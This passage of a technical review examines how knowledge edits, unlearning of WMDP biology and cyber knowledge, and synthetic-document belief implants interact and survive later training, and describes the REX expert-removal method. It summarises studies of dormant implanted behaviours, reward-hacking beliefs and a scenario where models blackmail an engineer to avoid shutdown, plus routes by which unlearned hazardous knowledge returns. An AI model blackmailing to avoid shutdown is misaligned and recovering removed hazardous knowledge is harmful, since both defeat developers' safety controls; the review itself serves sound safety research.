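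The experiments combined three knowledge editors with three unlearning methods, testing all nine pairs in both orders. The editors were finetuning, MEMIT and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Finetuning is ordinary training on the new answers, and here it changed mainly layers 4 to 8, the same layers that MEMIT edited. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU, all aimed at the biology and cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP.

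Edit success, the main measure of the edits, compares the tokens in the model's answer with those in the intended answer and ranges from 0 to 1. The unedited model scored 0.02. Without unlearning, finetuning reached 0.99, LoRA 1.00 and MEMIT 0.89.

### Order-free error and order sensitivity

Let $s_{EU}$ be a score, such as edit success, when the edits come first and the unlearning second, and let $s_{UE}$ be the same score in the opposite order. Kolbeinsson and colleagues define two measures. Order-free error is the distance between the better order and a perfect score. Order sensitivity is the gap between the two orders:

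$$E = 1-\max(s_{EU},\,s_{UE}) \qquad\qquad S = \lvert s_{EU}-s_{UE}\rvert$$

When an intervention can be applied at several strengths, as compression can, each order gives a curve of scores. Order-free error is the area above whichever curve is higher, and order sensitivity is the area between the two. The edits and the unlearning runs had one setting each, so each order gives a single score and the simpler definitions are enough.

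The formula printed in the paper has a minimum where the accompanying text describes a maximum, but the reported results fit only the maximum. For finetuning edits combined with gradient difference, the reported error is 0.01, which means a score of 0.99, and the sensitivity is 0.67. If 0.99 were the worse of the two scores, the better one would be 1.66, which is impossible. So 0.99 is the better score, and the worse one is 0.99 − 0.67 = 0.32. In a talk about the work, O'Brien also described the measure as the maximum performance a pair can reach.

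The same calculation applies to the other pairs. LoRA edits combined with gradient ascent have an error of 0.00 and a sensitivity of 1.00, so the model gives every new answer when the two methods are applied in one order and none when the order is reversed. A developer who picked the wrong order would therefore lose all the edits, despite the error of zero. With RMU, edit success differs by at most 0.01 between the two orders.

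Neither measure identifies the bad order. The raw scores in the paper's appendix do:

| Pair | Edit success, edits first | Edit success, unlearning first | WMDP, edits first | WMDP, unlearning first | MMLU, edits first | MMLU, unlearning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.07 | 47% | 47% | 53% | 52% |
| MEMIT, gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.48 | 40% | 45% | 45% | 49% |
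| LoRA, gradient ascent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 28% | 34% | 29% | 36% |
| Finetuning, gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.99 | 29% | 29% | 41% | 59% |
| MEMIT, gradient difference | 0.53 | 0.93 | 26% | 28% | 36% | 58% |
| LoRA, gradient difference | 0.44 | 1.00 | 30% | 54% | 45% | 59% |
| Finetuning, RMU | 0.99 | 1.00 | 28% | 32% | 56% | 57% |
| MEMIT, RMU | 0.96 | 0.97 | 29% | 30% | 56% | 56% |
| LoRA, RMU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% | 29% | 52% | 56% |

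The untouched model scored 58% on WMDP and 62% on MMLU. These scores fell to 46% and 50% with gradient ascent alone, 26% and 52% with gradient difference, and 29% and 57% with RMU.

Editing before unlearning is the worse order for the edits, since edit success was never higher than in the reverse order. WMDP scores were usually slightly lower (better) when unlearning came last. The second intervention therefore tends to do better, as one would expect if each disturbs what is already there.

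Small differences in the table don't mean much. For example, MEMIT edits scored 0.89 alone and 0.96 when RMU was applied afterwards, even though RMU has no obvious way to strengthen an edit. WMDP scores vary less, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point across repeated unlearning runs. The four-point gap for finetuning and RMU is therefore probably real, and it means editing an unlearned model brought back a little of the hazardous knowledge.

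### A pair that fails in both orders

In one of the nine pairs, editing reversed most of the unlearning. Gradient difference alone lowered the WMDP score from 58% to 26%, but the score rose to 54% after LoRA editing added 50 harmless facts to the model. The kept share, meaning the fraction of the original drop that remained, was only about one eighth. This pair contradicts Kolbeinsson and colleagues' claim that, gradient ascent aside, editing does not disrupt the model's ability to forget.

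Neither order gives the developer both successful edits and effective unlearning. When the edits come first, unlearning works reasonably well, with 30% accuracy on WMDP, but edit success falls to 0.44.

This is hard to see in the published summary measures. The pair's order-free error is 0.00 for edit success and 0.30 for WMDP, where a low score is good and the error is the lower of the two orders' scores. These good-looking results come from opposite orders, so no single model achieves both. The problem does show up in order sensitivity, which is 0.56 for the edits and 0.24 for WMDP. A developer who uses these measures should calculate all the scores for each order separately before choosing between the orders.

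It is unclear why LoRA did this. LoRA may have retrained the model more heavily, since it ran for 70 steps, compared with 25 for finetuning, and used a much higher learning rate, as LoRA usually requires. But the same LoRA edits left RMU's unlearning intact, so the way gradient difference suppresses knowledge must also matter.

### MMLU as a check for interference

MMLU is a poor check for interference. Two models both scored 52% on it, but the one with LoRA edits followed by RMU gave all the new answers and scored 30% on WMDP, while the one with gradient ascent followed by finetuning edits gave almost none of them and scored 47%.

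The failed LoRA pair is a more worrying example. With unlearning first, it scored 59% on MMLU, tied for the best in the table, but 54% on WMDP. Finetuning after gradient difference also scored 59% on MMLU, with nearly the same edit success, but only 29% on WMDP. Anyone comparing these two models only on MMLU and edit success would have had no reason to reject the LoRA model, which had recovered most of its hazardous knowledge.

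This isn't surprising, because fifty edited facts are far too few to affect a broad test of general knowledge, and a model that regains some biology knowledge won't score lower on MMLU and may score slightly higher. Kolbeinsson and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their compression experiments, where reordering one pair changed edit success by 0.24 but didn't change MMLU.

MMLU can still detect severe damage. When gradient difference was applied after the edits, MMLU fell to between 36% and 45%, well below the 52% it reached on the unedited model. A drop that large is enough to reject a model, but a steady score is little evidence of whether the edits or the unlearning survived.

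### Why RMU might combine better

Separate layers do not explain why RMU and the editors interfered so little with each other. Kolbeinsson and colleagues first applied RMU at layer 3 and MEMIT at layers 4 to 8, so the two methods changed mostly different weights. When they repeated the experiment with overlapping layers, order sensitivity for edit success was 0.00, compared with 0.01 for separate layers, and the best WMDP score improved slightly, from 29% to 27%.

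Unlearning can make edits less effective even when it changes different layers. To save memory, the team applied gradient difference to only the last 16 of the model's 32 layers. MEMIT had edited layers 4 to 8, so unlearning left the edited weights unchanged, yet edit success fell from 0.89 to 0.53. The edits were still in the model, but the later layers turned them into the right answer less often. A developer therefore can't confirm that an edit still works by checking that the edited weights haven't changed.

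Kolbeinsson and colleagues instead attribute this to the methods' precision. RMU redirects hidden states only on text that resembles the forget set, and MEMIT changes only the targeted associations, so the two should rarely interfere with each other when their targets differ. This is plausible, but they didn't measure precision separately. O'Brien said in the talk that they studied how interventions affect top-level scores but didn't examine in depth which properties cause those effects.

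The loss functions may be a further reason, though this is also untested. Both methods used ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set. Gradient difference trains the model to predict that text, which doesn't contain the edited answers, so nothing in the loss protects them. RMU compares the model's hidden states with those of a frozen copy made just before unlearning, which includes any earlier edits. Its loss therefore discourages changes to the edited model, at least on text that resembles the retain set, as questions about hockey teams probably do.

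Another possible explanation is that the gradient difference runs went wrong. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and the untouched model's was 5.5. Gradient difference alone gave 4.5, but applying it after finetuning edits gave about 10³¹, so the model had stopped working as a language model on that text. The team had searched for good settings on Llama 3 8B, apparently without edits, and gradient difference may need new settings once a model has been edited. This can't fully explain the result, because when gradient difference followed LoRA edits, perplexity rose only from 19 to 29 and more than half of the edit success still disappeared. Still, some of the sensitivity attributed to the method may come from one choice of settings.

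Gradient ascent wrecked the model even when no edits had been made, leaving its perplexity too large to compute. LoRA could still teach the wrecked model 50 answers afterwards, so a perfect edit score doesn't show that the rest of the model works.

### How far the result carries

The combination of MEMIT and RMU also worked on two other models. On Mistral 7B, order sensitivity was 0.03 for edit success and 0.00 for WMDP. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, edit success was 0.94 with the edits first and 0.89 with RMU first, which reversed the small advantage of editing last. On Yi 1.5 9B, the team found no settings at which RMU worked.

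These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues say it is unknown whether their results hold at other scales. They didn't test SDF or AlphaEdit. Their hardest test of the edits used ten rephrasings of each question, and finetuning edits scored 0.82 on it both with and without later RMU. They didn't check whether the model used the new facts in other tasks. They also didn't measure refusals, even on the instruction-tuned model. Their "locality" score was meant to detect damage to unrelated facts, but it couldn't detect much because the untouched model already scored only 0.04.

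Whether edits and unlearning can coexist may depend most on the choice of targets. The edits covered general trivia and the unlearning covered biology and hacking, and the team suggests that the two coexisted partly because these subjects are far apart. A developer may well need to edit and unlearn more closely related knowledge, for example to correct outdated treatment advice for a disease while removing knowledge of how to make the pathogen more dangerous.

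### When edits and unlearning concern the same subject

No published experiment appears to have applied edits and unlearning one after the other, in both orders, to overlapping hazardous knowledge. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) puts editing and unlearning into a common framework but compares them as separate updates. The closest test of combining them trains a model for both at once, using harmless facts.

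Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Editing-Unlearning Conflicts*, start from the gradients, the directions in which each loss would change the weights. They say that the editing loss $\mathcal{L}_e$ and the unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}_u$ conflict when

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_e^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_u \le 0$$

so that, except where this product is exactly zero, a small step that helps one goal hurts the other. Editing raises the probability of the answers in its data set, and gradient ascent lowers the probability of those in the forget set. If the two sets were identical, the gradients would be exact opposites. They prove that the conflict remains when the sets are merely close:

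$$d_{TV}(D_e,D_u)\le\frac{1}{2C}\max\left(\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_e\rVert,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_u\rVert\right)$$

The distance $d_{TV}$ is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets that share no examples, and $C$ limits how fast the log-probabilities can change with the weights.

Since $C$ also limits the size of the gradients, the right-hand side can't be much more than one half, and the theorem applies only if the two sets share about half of their question-and-answer pairs. A developer is unlikely to teach a model the same answers that it is supposed to forget. When an edit replaces "350°F" with "450°F", the pairs differ and the two goals help each other, because a higher probability for the new answer leaves less for the old one. *CoME* (2025) uses this by unlearning the outdated version of a fact as part of the edit.

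Zhang, Chen and colleagues took 40 of the invented writers from the TOFU benchmark. In one experiment, the model had to forget the answers to half of the questions about each writer and learn new answers to the rest. In the other, it had to forget 20 writers completely and learn new answers about the remaining 20. They trained the model on both goals together with LLM-Surgery, an existing method that adds up the losses. The gradients for the two goals conflicted in most training steps, and more often when both goals concerned the same writers.

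Each edit was scored by how much of the new answer's wording appeared in the model's reply. Even a reply that gives the old answer scores well above zero, because the old and new answers share many words. When the edits and the training covered the same writers, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 0.45 to 0.30. When they covered different writers, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. Mistral 7B's score fell by 0.10 and 0.04 in the same two cases. On balance, the training weakened the edits, especially where the subjects overlapped.

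Overlap can't be the only cause, because LLM-Surgery also failed to teach Llama 3 new facts from zsRE when the material to forget was unrelated harmful advice. In another run, with plain joint finetuning, the model learned the edits almost perfectly (0.99) but favoured the answers it was meant to forget more than before. So the settings can determine whether the editing or the unlearning fails.

Their own method, LOKA, separates editing from unlearning. Where the gradients conflict too often, it trains one copy of a weight matrix for the edits and another for the unlearning. A small classifier decides whether a question needs any of these copies, and if so, the system picks the one that matches the question most closely. When tested on the same writers, Llama 3 reached an edit score of 0.97, or 0.66 on rephrased questions, and the probability of the forgotten answers fell to nearly zero.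 But the original matrix stays in the system to answer everything else. Anyone who has the model's files could use that matrix for every question and get the forgotten facts back, so the method suits a model behind a company's own interface better than one with public weights.

*RESTOR* (2024) covers a different case, where unlearning targets the edit itself. The researchers trained a model on false facts about certain entities, applied unlearning to remove them, and checked whether the model's original correct answers returned. Gradient ascent and KL minimisation failed to restore those answers, and sometimes damaged what the model still knew about the same entities. A developer who wants to undo an edit would do better to return to a saved copy of the earlier weights than to unlearn the implanted fact.

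## Whether later training erases edits and implanted beliefs

A developer who corrects a model's facts and then trains it to refuse harmful requests needs the corrections to survive that training. No published experiment appears to have tested this order directly. The closest studies edit a model and then train it on ordinary tasks, such as answering common-sense questions or classifying film reviews. They suggest that direct weight edits often don't survive, while facts implanted with SDF can last much better. But a model may keep stating an implanted belief after it has stopped acting on it.

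### Direct edits after ordinary fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, ran the largest test, with 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. Besides MEMIT and AlphaEdit, they used MEND, an older editor in which a small auxiliary network turns a single example into a weight change. They edited 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts, then fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions or on HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. They used LoRA, a close variant called DoRA, or full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

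These are the success rates for 1,000 zsRE edits, before and after training on the common-sense questions:

| Model | Editor | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 98.98% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
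| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

Across all the zsRE runs with these two editors, full fine-tuning removed an average of 38.1% of the edits' original success, and LoRA and DoRA each removed 29–30%. The loss from full fine-tuning varied widely, with 4.5% in GPT-J and 74.4% in Llama 2. In GPT2-XL, it depended on the editor. MEMIT's edits did slightly better after full fine-tuning, while AlphaEdit's lost about 73% of their success.

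Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's larger weight matrices make its edits more robust. The amount of training may matter just as much, because the same recipe can change some models' weights much more than others'.

Larger batches of edits were usually more fragile. LoRA fine-tuning lowered the success of MEMIT edits on GPT-J by 10 points for 100 edits and by 30 points for 10,000. DoRA fine-tuning lowered the success of 1,000 MEND edits by about 18 points in each of four models. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA left fewer working edits than fine-tuning on the common-sense questions in five of six published comparisons, perhaps because HotpotQA contains more factual knowledge.

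Some edits remained as effective after later training, or became more so. On CounterFact, a data set of deliberately false statements, GPT-J's success rate with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits rose from 98.35% to 99.70% after LoRA fine-tuning. CounterFact is an easier test than zsRE because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one.

Cheng and colleagues also found "emergent" edits, which failed at first and began to work after fine-tuning. One edit was meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". Their explanation is that edits in the same batch can suppress one another, so erasing some lets others take effect.

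### Counting the edits that flip

Because some edits emerge while others vanish, a steady success rate can hide a lot of change. Cheng and colleagues therefore introduce the edit flip ratio:

$$\text{EFR}=\frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning but fail after it}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}$$

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 edits and 900 of them work. Fine-tuning then breaks 180 of the 900 but makes 60 of the 100 failures work. The flip ratio is 180/900, or 20%. The success rate falls only from 90% to 78%, because the 60 new successes offset some of the losses.

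The published flip ratios are hard to use, however, because they don't fit the published success rates. For 10,000 CounterFact edits made with MEMIT in GPT-J, LoRA lowered the success rate by 4.76 points, but the reported flip ratio is 22.39%. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to emergent edits, which start working only after fine-tuning. Fewer than 1% of these edits could have emerged, too few to explain this gap, because 99.10% already worked before fine-tuning.

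In other cases the flip ratio is too low. The study's highest, 25.27%, is for 10,000 zsRE edits made to GPT-J with AlphaEdit. The success rate of these edits fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, so at least 44% of the working edits must have flipped. Perhaps the two measures use different criteria for success. The flip ratio is still a good idea, but a developer should calculate it from the same yes-or-no results as the success rate.

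### Why AlphaEdit's edits are fragile

Fine-tuning usually weakened AlphaEdit's edits more than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's score by 35 points and MEMIT's by 10. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because AlphaEdit writes its edits in the null space, the directions that preserved facts hardly use. If the fine-tuning data hardly use those directions either, fine-tuning can overwrite the edits with almost no effect on the training loss.

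This would explain why the edits have no protection, but not what disturbs them. With key $k$ and value $v=Wk$, the gradient from one training example is

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=g\,k^{\top}$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $v$. Plain gradient descent therefore changes $W$ only along keys that occur in the training data, and it should leave unused directions alone. Something else has to push on them. LoRA could do it, since it starts from a random matrix that mixes all directions, and so could the usual optimisers, which rescale the step for each weight separately. Training the earlier layers would also change the keys themselves. Cheng and colleagues offer the null-space account only as a possibility and did not test it.

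In their measurements, fine-tuning moved the hidden states much further than editing did, across all layers and in a nearly unrelated direction. A model that was both edited and fine-tuned ended up close to one that was only fine-tuned. The edits that vanished had also made smaller changes to begin with.

Freezing the edited layers did not preserve the edits when Cheng and colleagues tested it in Llama 2. They made the edits with AlphaEdit and then trained only the other layers. Success on CounterFact fell from 96% to 72% with 100 edits, and from 100% to about 60% with 1,000. Surprisingly, they report that training every layer did less harm, leaving success at 98% and 91%. These two figures may be a mix-up, because they also appear elsewhere in the paper as results for GPT2-XL, where the corresponding entries for Llama 2 are between 48% and 66%.

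### Edited facts and original facts

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how well 50 edited facts and 100 facts learned in pretraining survived fine-tuning. If fine-tuning erased both kinds at the same rate, editing would not be to blame for the loss. They chose only facts that the model originally knew with some confidence, and removed any fine-tuning text that shared keywords with those facts. They also trained every model to the same stopping point, which makes their comparison of editing methods fairer.

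In the Llama 3 8B experiment, the later training used general instruction data. Like refusal training, it teaches the model from example answers. Every edit had worked before this training. Afterward, the model still gave the new answer for 37% of the edits made with ROME, 63% of those made by fine-tuning a single layer, and 82% of those made with MALMEN, which like MEND uses an auxiliary network. The model kept 82–83% of the original facts.

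Fine-tuning affected MALMEN's edits more than the model's original knowledge, although the two ended at similar levels. The edits fell from 100% to 82% during fine-tuning. The original facts had already dropped from 100% to about 80% when the team edited the model, and fine-tuning hardly affected them.

How well edits survived also depended on the format of the training data. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits survived poorly after training on web text, film reviews or instructions, but better than any other editor's after training on short factual statements in the style of the edits. Refusal data look nothing like those statements, so ROME's edits may survive refusal training poorly too.

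When an edit is lost, the original answer usually doesn't come back. Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to say that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, which raised the probability of "Apple" to 0.992. After two passes of fine-tuning on web text, the most probable answer was "Intel", at 0.247, and neither "Apple" nor "Microsoft" was in the top three. Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing. In one of their examples, an edit replaced Paris with Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model's answer was London. A test that only checks whether the old answer has returned would miss both losses. The Windows Mobile example also shows that high confidence just after an edit is a poor guide to how long the edit will last.

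Freezing layers worked better for Wen and Zhang. When they trained only the layers after the 40th in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, edits in layer 1 survived as well as the model's original facts did. However, they were protecting a single fact in a single layer, whereas AlphaEdit spreads hundreds of facts over several layers. Later layers also still have to turn each edited value into the right answer. Freezing most of the network also makes it slower to train and limits what it can learn.

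### Beliefs implanted with documents

Wen and Zhang suggest that original facts last longer because they appeared in the training data in many wordings. SDF also presents a claim in many wordings, so its effects might last longer too.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B, before any chat training, on synthetic documents about an AI with a hidden concern for animal welfare. They then trained it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. Afterward, the model still gave invented entities from the documents, such as companies, a 94–95% probability of being real, compared with 53% for a control model trained only on ordinary web text.

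The behaviour described in the documents was weaker. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 46 for the animal-welfare trait, compared with 29 for the control. Running SDF after the chat training instead of before it raised the score to 66 but lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 92% to 3%.

Nutter and colleagues propose a compromise called grafting. They train the pretrained model with SDF, then add the resulting change in weights to the chat-trained version. The grafted model scored 72 on the trait and 65% on mathematics. They did not train the grafted models further in this experiment, so it is unclear how well a graft would survive refusal training.

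### SDF followed by training toward the same goal

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) combined SDF with supervised training and reinforcement learning, but they used SDF to implant values rather than a false fact. Some of their documents discuss Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, and others tell stories about AIs that act in line with it. One of their main tests is a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an engineer to try to avoid being shut down.

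Training on a large set of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The team tested supervised training separately on Claude Sonnet 4, averaging the misbehavior rate over three scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on examples in which the model did not misbehave reduced this average from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the replies also reasoned about ethics and values. For reinforcement learning, the team added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training tasks, which made the model improve somewhat faster. These effects come from different models and tests, so they can't be added or ranked.

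To test whether the effect of SDF lasts, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to four versions of a smaller Claude model. One version had received only general supervised training. The other three had also received SDF on the constitution, followed by different kinds of supervised data. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout this training. Reinforcement learning also improved the models' recall of the constitution, which the team can't fully explain.

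This is the closest thing to a test with refusal data, since Anthropic's basic harmlessness tasks mostly contain harmful requests or jailbreak attempts. But the documents and the later training had the same goal, so the result doesn't show that a false claim about virology would survive refusal training, which wouldn't reinforce it.

### When later training is unrelated or pulls the other way

The effects of SDF have lasted less well in less favourable conditions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The team trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on documents about AIs that behave badly, then trained both on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. Afterwards, the copies still differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice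 questions similar to the documents, but they behaved much alike in most of the conversation tests. In tests where the model acts on its own with tools, their average scores were no different from those of a model that had seen neither set of documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the study that supplied the documents, reports more encouraging results in smaller models, where later training dampened the effects but did not remove them.

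Nutter and colleagues found that a bigger model lost much of its trained behaviour. They tested versions of a 120-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on constitutional documents. Before chat training, the model's blackmail rate was 0%, compared with 19% for a control. The rate was 31.5% after supervised training, compared with 37% for the control, and 32.5% after reinforcement learning, compared with 45% for the control. The documents still reduced blackmail a little after both stages.

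Later training that directly conflicts with what a model was taught can do more damage, even with very little data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that sets out fair rules for choosing a crew. They then trained it on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either following the charter or minimising cost. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing only 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice cut this to 13%.

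The model with the conflicting examples could still recite the charter and endorsed the rules about as often as before. A developer who tested the implanted belief only by asking the model about it would have found nothing wrong.

An implanted belief can also change the effect of later training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a model on documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of solving the task) as acceptable and useful to developers. They hoped this would stop the model from becoming misaligned in other ways when it later learned to reward hack. The model passed their tests of belief depth, which included arguments against the belief. But after reinforcement learning taught it to reward hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across four runs, while models that had not seen the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

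### When later training brings out something dormant

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that later training can also activate behaviors implanted by training on documents. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 documents about Ducky, a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone had almost no visible effect. After the team fine-tuned the model on examples of only the duck style, it began urging users to let their friendships fade.

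In the composition experiment, the team added 1,000 documents about a different character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. The team had a language model check the whole collection to confirm that no document linked the duck style to whisky. After fine-tuning on the duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to questions designed to elicit this. With two other sets of characters, the equivalent rates were 71% and 100%. Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone produced the third behaviour, which was recommending whisky in the first set.

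The effect was fairly specific. In the simpler version with one character, fine-tuning on the trait from the documents brought out the hidden behaviour 49–93% of the time, while fine-tuning on a similar trait, such as explaining science like a teacher, did so at most 10% of the time. A developer could therefore run several kinds of later training without seeing the hidden behaviour.

Unlearning the hidden behaviour with NPO after the document training kept it at 0% when Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the other trait. However, they had to know which behaviour to unlearn, and they removed a habit rather than a body of hazardous knowledge.

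Developers can use the same mechanism deliberately. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, and the models learned different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

### What may carry over to refusal training

Except for Anthropic's harmlessness training, the later training in these studies used ordinary task data or examples of some other behaviour, not refusals. The likely effect of refusal training depends on whether the refusals concern the edited facts.

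If the refusal examples don't mention the edited facts, refusal training is probably much like other instruction training, and the results for Llama 3 8B are the best available guide. They suggest that a developer could lose more than half of a set of ROME edits. The loss may be smaller if the refusal training is short, since Wen and Zhang drew on a set of 100,000 instruction examples.

If the refusals do concern the edited subject, as with the false ricin recipe, they make the model less likely to state the false version but don't teach it that another version is correct. The false belief may well survive, as the charter did in the trading experiment. The results with Ducky suggest that if the synthetic documents describe an AI that refuses certain requests and also has some unwanted trait, refusal training might bring out that trait, though nobody has tested this.

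The edits may also make the refusal training less effective. Cheng and colleagues gave edited and unedited models the same fine-tuning on question answering, and the edited models did worse on that task, by 6% on average with LoRA and 15% with full fine-tuning. It isn't known whether refusals would suffer in the same way.

If direct edits are lost, a developer can easily make them again. But the new edits then come after the refusal training, so the developer needs to test the refusals again.

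## Whether later training restores unlearned knowledge

Later training usually restores unlearned knowledge, an effect researchers call relearning. If a developer uses unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge and then trains the model to chat or follow instructions, most of the knowledge tends to come back, even when the new data don't contain it. Edits also fade under later training, but unlike an unlearned model, a model that loses an edit rarely recovers its old answer.

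### Nine methods after the same fine-tuning

The most direct evidence comes from an October 2026 study at Shanghai AI Laboratory, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Jin, Ma and colleagues applied nine existing unlearning methods to three open models, Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4, and compared them with their own method, REX. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same 250 million tokens of instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science material. This data taught the original models almost no biology. For example, Qwen3.5's score on the WMDP biology questions rose only from 83.2% to 84.0%.

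In the biology runs, gradient ascent and a method called CEU wrecked all three models. Two variants of gradient ascent wrecked Intern-S2 and Gemma 4 and removed almost nothing from Qwen3.5. That left RMU, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO (a version of NPO that needs no reference model) and PDU, which flattens the model's predictions on forget-set text. The table gives WMDP biology scores before and after the fine-tuning, with the kept share in brackets:

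| Method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% (13%) | 37.4% → 82.0% (3%) | 29.2% → 60.8% (36%) |
| Gradient difference | 81.0% → 82.2% (45%) | 66.9% → 83.0% (2%) | 28.6% → 77.4% (3%) |
| PDU | 47.8% → 81.8% (4%) | 54.8% → 82.7% (2%) | 69.4% → 78.5% (4%) |
| NPO | 76.4% → 76.0% (106%) | 76.9% → 77.6% (89%) | 65.0% → 67.8% (80%) |
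| SimNPO | 76.4% → 77.5% (84%) | 74.6% → 75.6% (89%) | 64.3% → 66.9% (82%) |
| REX | 32.4% → 42.8% (80%) | 29.6% → 55.0% (53%) | 33.6% → 41.3% (83%) |

The kept share is the fraction of the original drop that remains after later training:

$$\text{kept share}=\frac{W_B-W_{250\text{M}}}{W_B-W_0}$$

Here $W_B$ is the original model's score, $W_0$ is the score just after unlearning, and $W_{250\text{M}}$ is the score after 250 million tokens. For RMU on Qwen3.5, this gives (83.2 − 78.3)/(83.2 − 44.1), or about 13%. For REX it gives (83.2 − 42.8)/(83.2 − 32.4), or about 80%.

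Testing a model only before fine-tuning can be misleading. Gradient difference on Gemma 4 had the lowest score of any method in that column before fine-tuning, close to chance, but after it scored 1.5 points below the original model. Always choosing the longest answer scores far too low to explain this recovery, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

A high kept share is weak evidence of lasting unlearning if the method removed little knowledge. NPO kept all of its drop on Qwen3.5, but the drop was only 6.8 points, and the model also lost 5 points on MMLU. This looks more like lasting general damage than unlearning. Anyone who reports a kept share should also give the scores.

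Cybersecurity knowledge returned less completely. The two strongest existing methods for each model kept at most 63% of their drop, while REX kept at least 78%. On Gemma 4, REX finished only 1.5 points below PDU, so the case for REX is weaker there than in biology.

### How REX works

REX needs a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5 has 256 in each layer and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on. Jin and colleagues try to gather the hazardous knowledge into a few extra experts that they can later remove. These are the steps, with WMDP biology scores for Qwen3.5:

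1. In each layer, they find the eight experts that the router favours most for the biology forget set compared with ordinary web text. They add a copy of each as a new expert and scale down the original, here by half.
2. They train the model on both kinds of text with masked gradients. Biology text can change only the new experts, ordinary text can change only the old ones, and both can change the router. On ordinary text, the model has to manage without the new experts.
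3. During the same training, two extra losses teach the router to send biology text to the new experts and other text elsewhere. The complete model now scores 81.8%.
4. They cut out the new experts, which lowers the score to 62.9%.
5. They apply a light round of RMU to the remaining feed-forward networks in a few early layers, which lowers it to 32.4%.
6. They put the new experts back, which raises the score to 80.8%, and post-train this recombined model.
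7. They cut the new experts out again before delivery. The public model scores 42.8%. The developer can keep the complete version, which scores 81.7%, for approved researchers.

The first routing loss acts on $\bar z$, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts:

$$\text{loss on hazardous text}=\lambda_h\,[\tau_h-\bar z]_+\qquad\qquad \text{loss on ordinary text}=\lambda_s\,[\bar z-\tau_s]_+$$

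The brackets $[\ ]_+$ turn negative values into zero, and the constants $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_s$ set the strength of each part. For Qwen3.5, the floor $\tau_h$ is 0.75 and the ceiling $\tau_s$ is 0.02, so the loss is zero once the new experts get at least 75% of the weight on biology text and at most 2% on ordinary text. The second loss penalises new experts that rank too close to the router's top eight on ordinary text, because any expert in the top eight runs, even if its weight is tiny.

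Jin and colleagues call this "relocating" knowledge, which slightly overstates it. In four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 with biology, they set the new experts' learning rate to zero in the second step, so these experts remained near-exact copies while the rest of the model forgot. Still, the choice of experts matters. In Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of old experts at random left it at about 79%.

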